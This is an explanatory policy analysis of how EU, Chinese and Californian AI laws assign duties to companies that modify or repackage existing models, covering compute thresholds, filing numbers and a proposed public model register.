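A company that builds its own model into a product on the EU market is putting the model on the market, even if it keeps the weights private. If Cursor's product is available in the EU, Cursor is very likely the provider of Composer 2. It can't use the open-source exemption, but it only has to document its own training.

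Composer 2 might also count as a model with systemic risk, even though Kimi K2.5 probably doesn't. Kimi uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token, and Moonshot trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations.

If that is a quarter of Composer 2's total, the total is about 2.3 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold. Under the guidelines, a provider that starts from existing weights has to include the compute used to train them, so Cursor couldn't count only its own share. The estimate is rough, and some of what Cursor calls compute, such as failed experiments, might not count. A provider can also try to persuade the Commission that its model isn't among the most capable despite its size.

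The Act would not have made Cursor credit Kimi in the product at launch, where Moonshot's license required the name. But the Commission, in its template for the public summary of training data, asks modifiers to identify the model they started from. This may be the most useful duty in the Act for tracing lineage, because the answer is public and doesn't depend on a license. It applies only to modifiers above the threshold, who are few and mostly well known.

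### Article 25 and high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They apply to complete systems, not to models. Under Article 25, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in its amended form, another company takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

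- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If a company sells a general office assistant and a recruitment agency adapts it to rank applicants, the agency becomes the provider of the ranking system and the seller stops being responsible for it. No compute threshold applies, so the agency could take on a provider's duties by rewriting a few instructions. For products, this test is better than the one-third rule because it depends on how people use the system.

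The original provider still has to help the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to supply adequate technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that others may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A use restriction in a license could therefore also release a system's developer from the duty to help.

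The provider of a high-risk system must have written agreements with certain suppliers, and the amendment also added suppliers of AI models to that group. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the models are open. If the recruitment agency built its system on Q, it would apparently need a written agreement with Q's uploader. An anonymous uploader can't readily sign one, so a cautious company would choose a model from a supplier it can identify. Repackagers who want business users therefore have a reason to keep good records.

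None of this applies yet. The amendment postponed the main high-risk rules, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 71 of the Act also sets up an EU database of high-risk systems. Providers enter their own name and the system's name, purpose and status, among other details. If public authorities find that a high-risk system is missing from the database, they may not use it. The entry has no separate field for the underlying model, so a search for model A wouldn't reliably find the systems that contain it.

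Providers who conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk must register it too. The Commission wanted to drop this duty, according to Cooley, a law firm, but the final text keeps it with a shorter form. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. That list could eventually include a heavily retrained derivative like Composer 2, but not M or Q.

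### Enforcement so far

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, confirms that the amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place. The amendment also didn't alter the one-third rule, which comes from guidelines that aren't legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers that the office expects providers to have checked their models' classification and prepared their documents by now. The Commission did not publish the full list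 of recipients, but Zhang Ying reports in a legal commentary for the Chinese site Huxiu that they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. No reported action so far concerns a company that modified someone else's model, although such a company could be among the unnamed recipients.

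Derivatives are unlikely to be an early priority. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and its most urgent work concerns the largest developers. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can use a new complaints channel to report a provider whose documentation falls short (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). This could help a little when the developer is known, but when an anonymous upload is missing a record, there is often nobody to report.

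### China's filing numbers

China mostly avoids the question of when a modified model counts as a new one, because its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Coverage depends on who runs the service, so a company that only develops a model or uses one internally is exempt.

A public service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most chatbots, needs one of two approvals. The full route is a filing, in which the company submits a safety assessment and details of its training data to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The national office then reviews the case. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies making a filing were expected to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of sampled answers were acceptable.

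An app that directly calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a lighter registration with the provincial office. China's Cyberspace Administration reported in January 2025 that 302 services had completed a filing by the end of 2024, and that another 105 apps and functions had registered during 2024.

The notice also requires each app to display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, either in a prominent place or on its product page. A typical filing number, such as `Beijing-YunQue-20230821` for a ByteDance model, combines the place, the model's name and a date. Anyone can look up the number in the public list to find the company behind it. In effect, the law imposes an attribution duty like the one in Moonshot's license, but it applies to every app and a regulator enforces it.

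Suppose a travel company wants to offer a chatbot in China based on Alibaba's Qwen. Its duties depend on how it runs the model:

1. If it sends customers' questions to Alibaba's filed service, it registers the app and displays Qwen's name and number.
2. If it downloads Qwen's open weights, fine-tunes them and runs the result on its own servers, it generally has to make a full filing. It is no longer just calling the filed service, and Alibaba's safety assessment didn't cover the modified model.
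3. If it runs an unmodified copy on its own servers, the position is less certain. The notice covers apps that call a filed model "directly" through an interface "or other means", which could include a local copy, and provincial offices have some discretion.

A company that takes the second route files under its own model's name and gets its own number, and the public list has no column for a parent model. An app that only calls Qwen therefore has to name Qwen publicly, while an app built from Qwen's weights can display a new name that doesn't reveal the base model. The regulator may learn of the base model from the company's filing, but users don't.

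Under China's rule, anyone who offers M, or the fifth fine-tune, as a public chatbot must get approval for it, however little compute went into the changes. The weakness is that approval covers the operator's service, not the weights. M's maker can upload M to a hub without filing anything, and the next operator to offer it as a public chatbot must get its own approval.

### Two definitions in California

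California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have tied derivatives closely to the original developer. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A "covered model derivative" was an unmodified copy of such a model, a copy modified in ways other than fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more operations than that, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer.

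The definition would have settled several questions that the EU guidelines leave open. A quantized copy would plainly have counted as a derivative, and a merge probably would have too. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have had to take reasonable care that a derivative's actions, and any critical harm they caused, could be traced to that derivative. No other law discussed here includes a similar duty.

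Because the limit was a fixed number of operations, the status of five fine-tunes that each used 20% of the base model's training compute would have depended on the size of that base. With a base of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, each fine-tune would have used 2.4 × 10^25, and all five models would have remained derivatives. With a base of 2 × 10^26, each would have used 4 × 10^25, and each fine-tuner would have become a developer if the cost test was also met.

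Open-source developers objected that they couldn't control what strangers did with published weights and that the risk of liability would discourage them from releasing any. Supporters replied that only the original developer could test a large model thoroughly before release. Both points are sound. The bill's "reasonable care" standard didn't make developers liable for everything others did with their models, but a developer would have struggled to predict how a court would apply it to the hundredth fine-tune. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it focused on the largest models regardless of where people used them.

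SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no category for derivatives. It covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Zhang notes that retraining counts towards the total. The operations counted include those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 brings the model under the law.

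If the company publishes the weights after the first stage and a second company does the reinforcement learning, SB 53 probably covers neither. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that person has used, and here neither company used enough alone. SB 53 therefore treats five fine-tunes by different people much as the EU guidelines do, though with a clearer result.

Before releasing a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, a developer must publish a report on its website that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Someone who knows that Q came from such a model could look up the restrictions there even if every copy of the license had disappeared. But the law doesn't require Q's uploader to link to the report.

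### What a public register of models could do

The existing records differ in how carefully anyone checks them, but all of them miss most of what happens on hubs.

| Record | What it contains | Who checks it | Does it reach an anonymous re-uploader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | High-risk systems, their providers and purposes | Providers enter the details; authorities can investigate | Only if they offer a high-risk system |
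| Chinese filing list | Public AI services, the companies behind them and their numbers | Regulators, before launch | Only if they run a public service in China |
| SB 53 reports | Frontier models, their intended uses and restrictions | The state can sue over false or missing reports | No |

China's list is the most reliable of the three because regulators review each filing before adding it. It is also the least suitable for a hub, because nobody could review thousands of new uploads a day that way.

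Some researchers have proposed registers of models instead of services. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a US national registry of large AI models, so that the government would at least know which ones existed. A register designed for compliance metadata would need to record only each model's permanent identifier, developer, parent models, training compute, license and date.

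The objection about cost depends on which models have to register. If each of Hugging Face's 2.9 million repositories needed an entry that took ten minutes to write, the work would take

2.9 million × 10 / 60 ≈ 480,000 hours,

or about 270 years of full-time work, before anyone checked an entry. Many hobbyists would refuse or enter nonsense. A register of base models above 10^23 operations would be far smaller, and their developers already know the answers. It would leave out nearly all derivatives, but a fingerprint of each base model's weights in the register would let a hub match many of them to an entry without the uploader's help. That would avoid the main weakness of the EU's SCIP database, where a recycler has no quick way to get from an object to its entry.

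Privacy is a stronger objection to registering individuals than to registering companies. A public list of everyone who has modified a model would expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a researcher testing a government's favored model for censorship. The register could show an account name, while the hub keeps the person's identity and releases it only under a court order. But hubs often have only an email address, so the order might reveal little.

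Companies worry that disclosing training compute and parent models can reveal their strategy to competitors, so the EU keeps the figures that providers send to the AI Office confidential. Confidentiality is reasonable for a closed model that nobody else can modify. It is harder to justify for published weights, because every serious modifier needs the compute figure to apply the one-third rule, and competitors can often estimate it from the model's size and training data.
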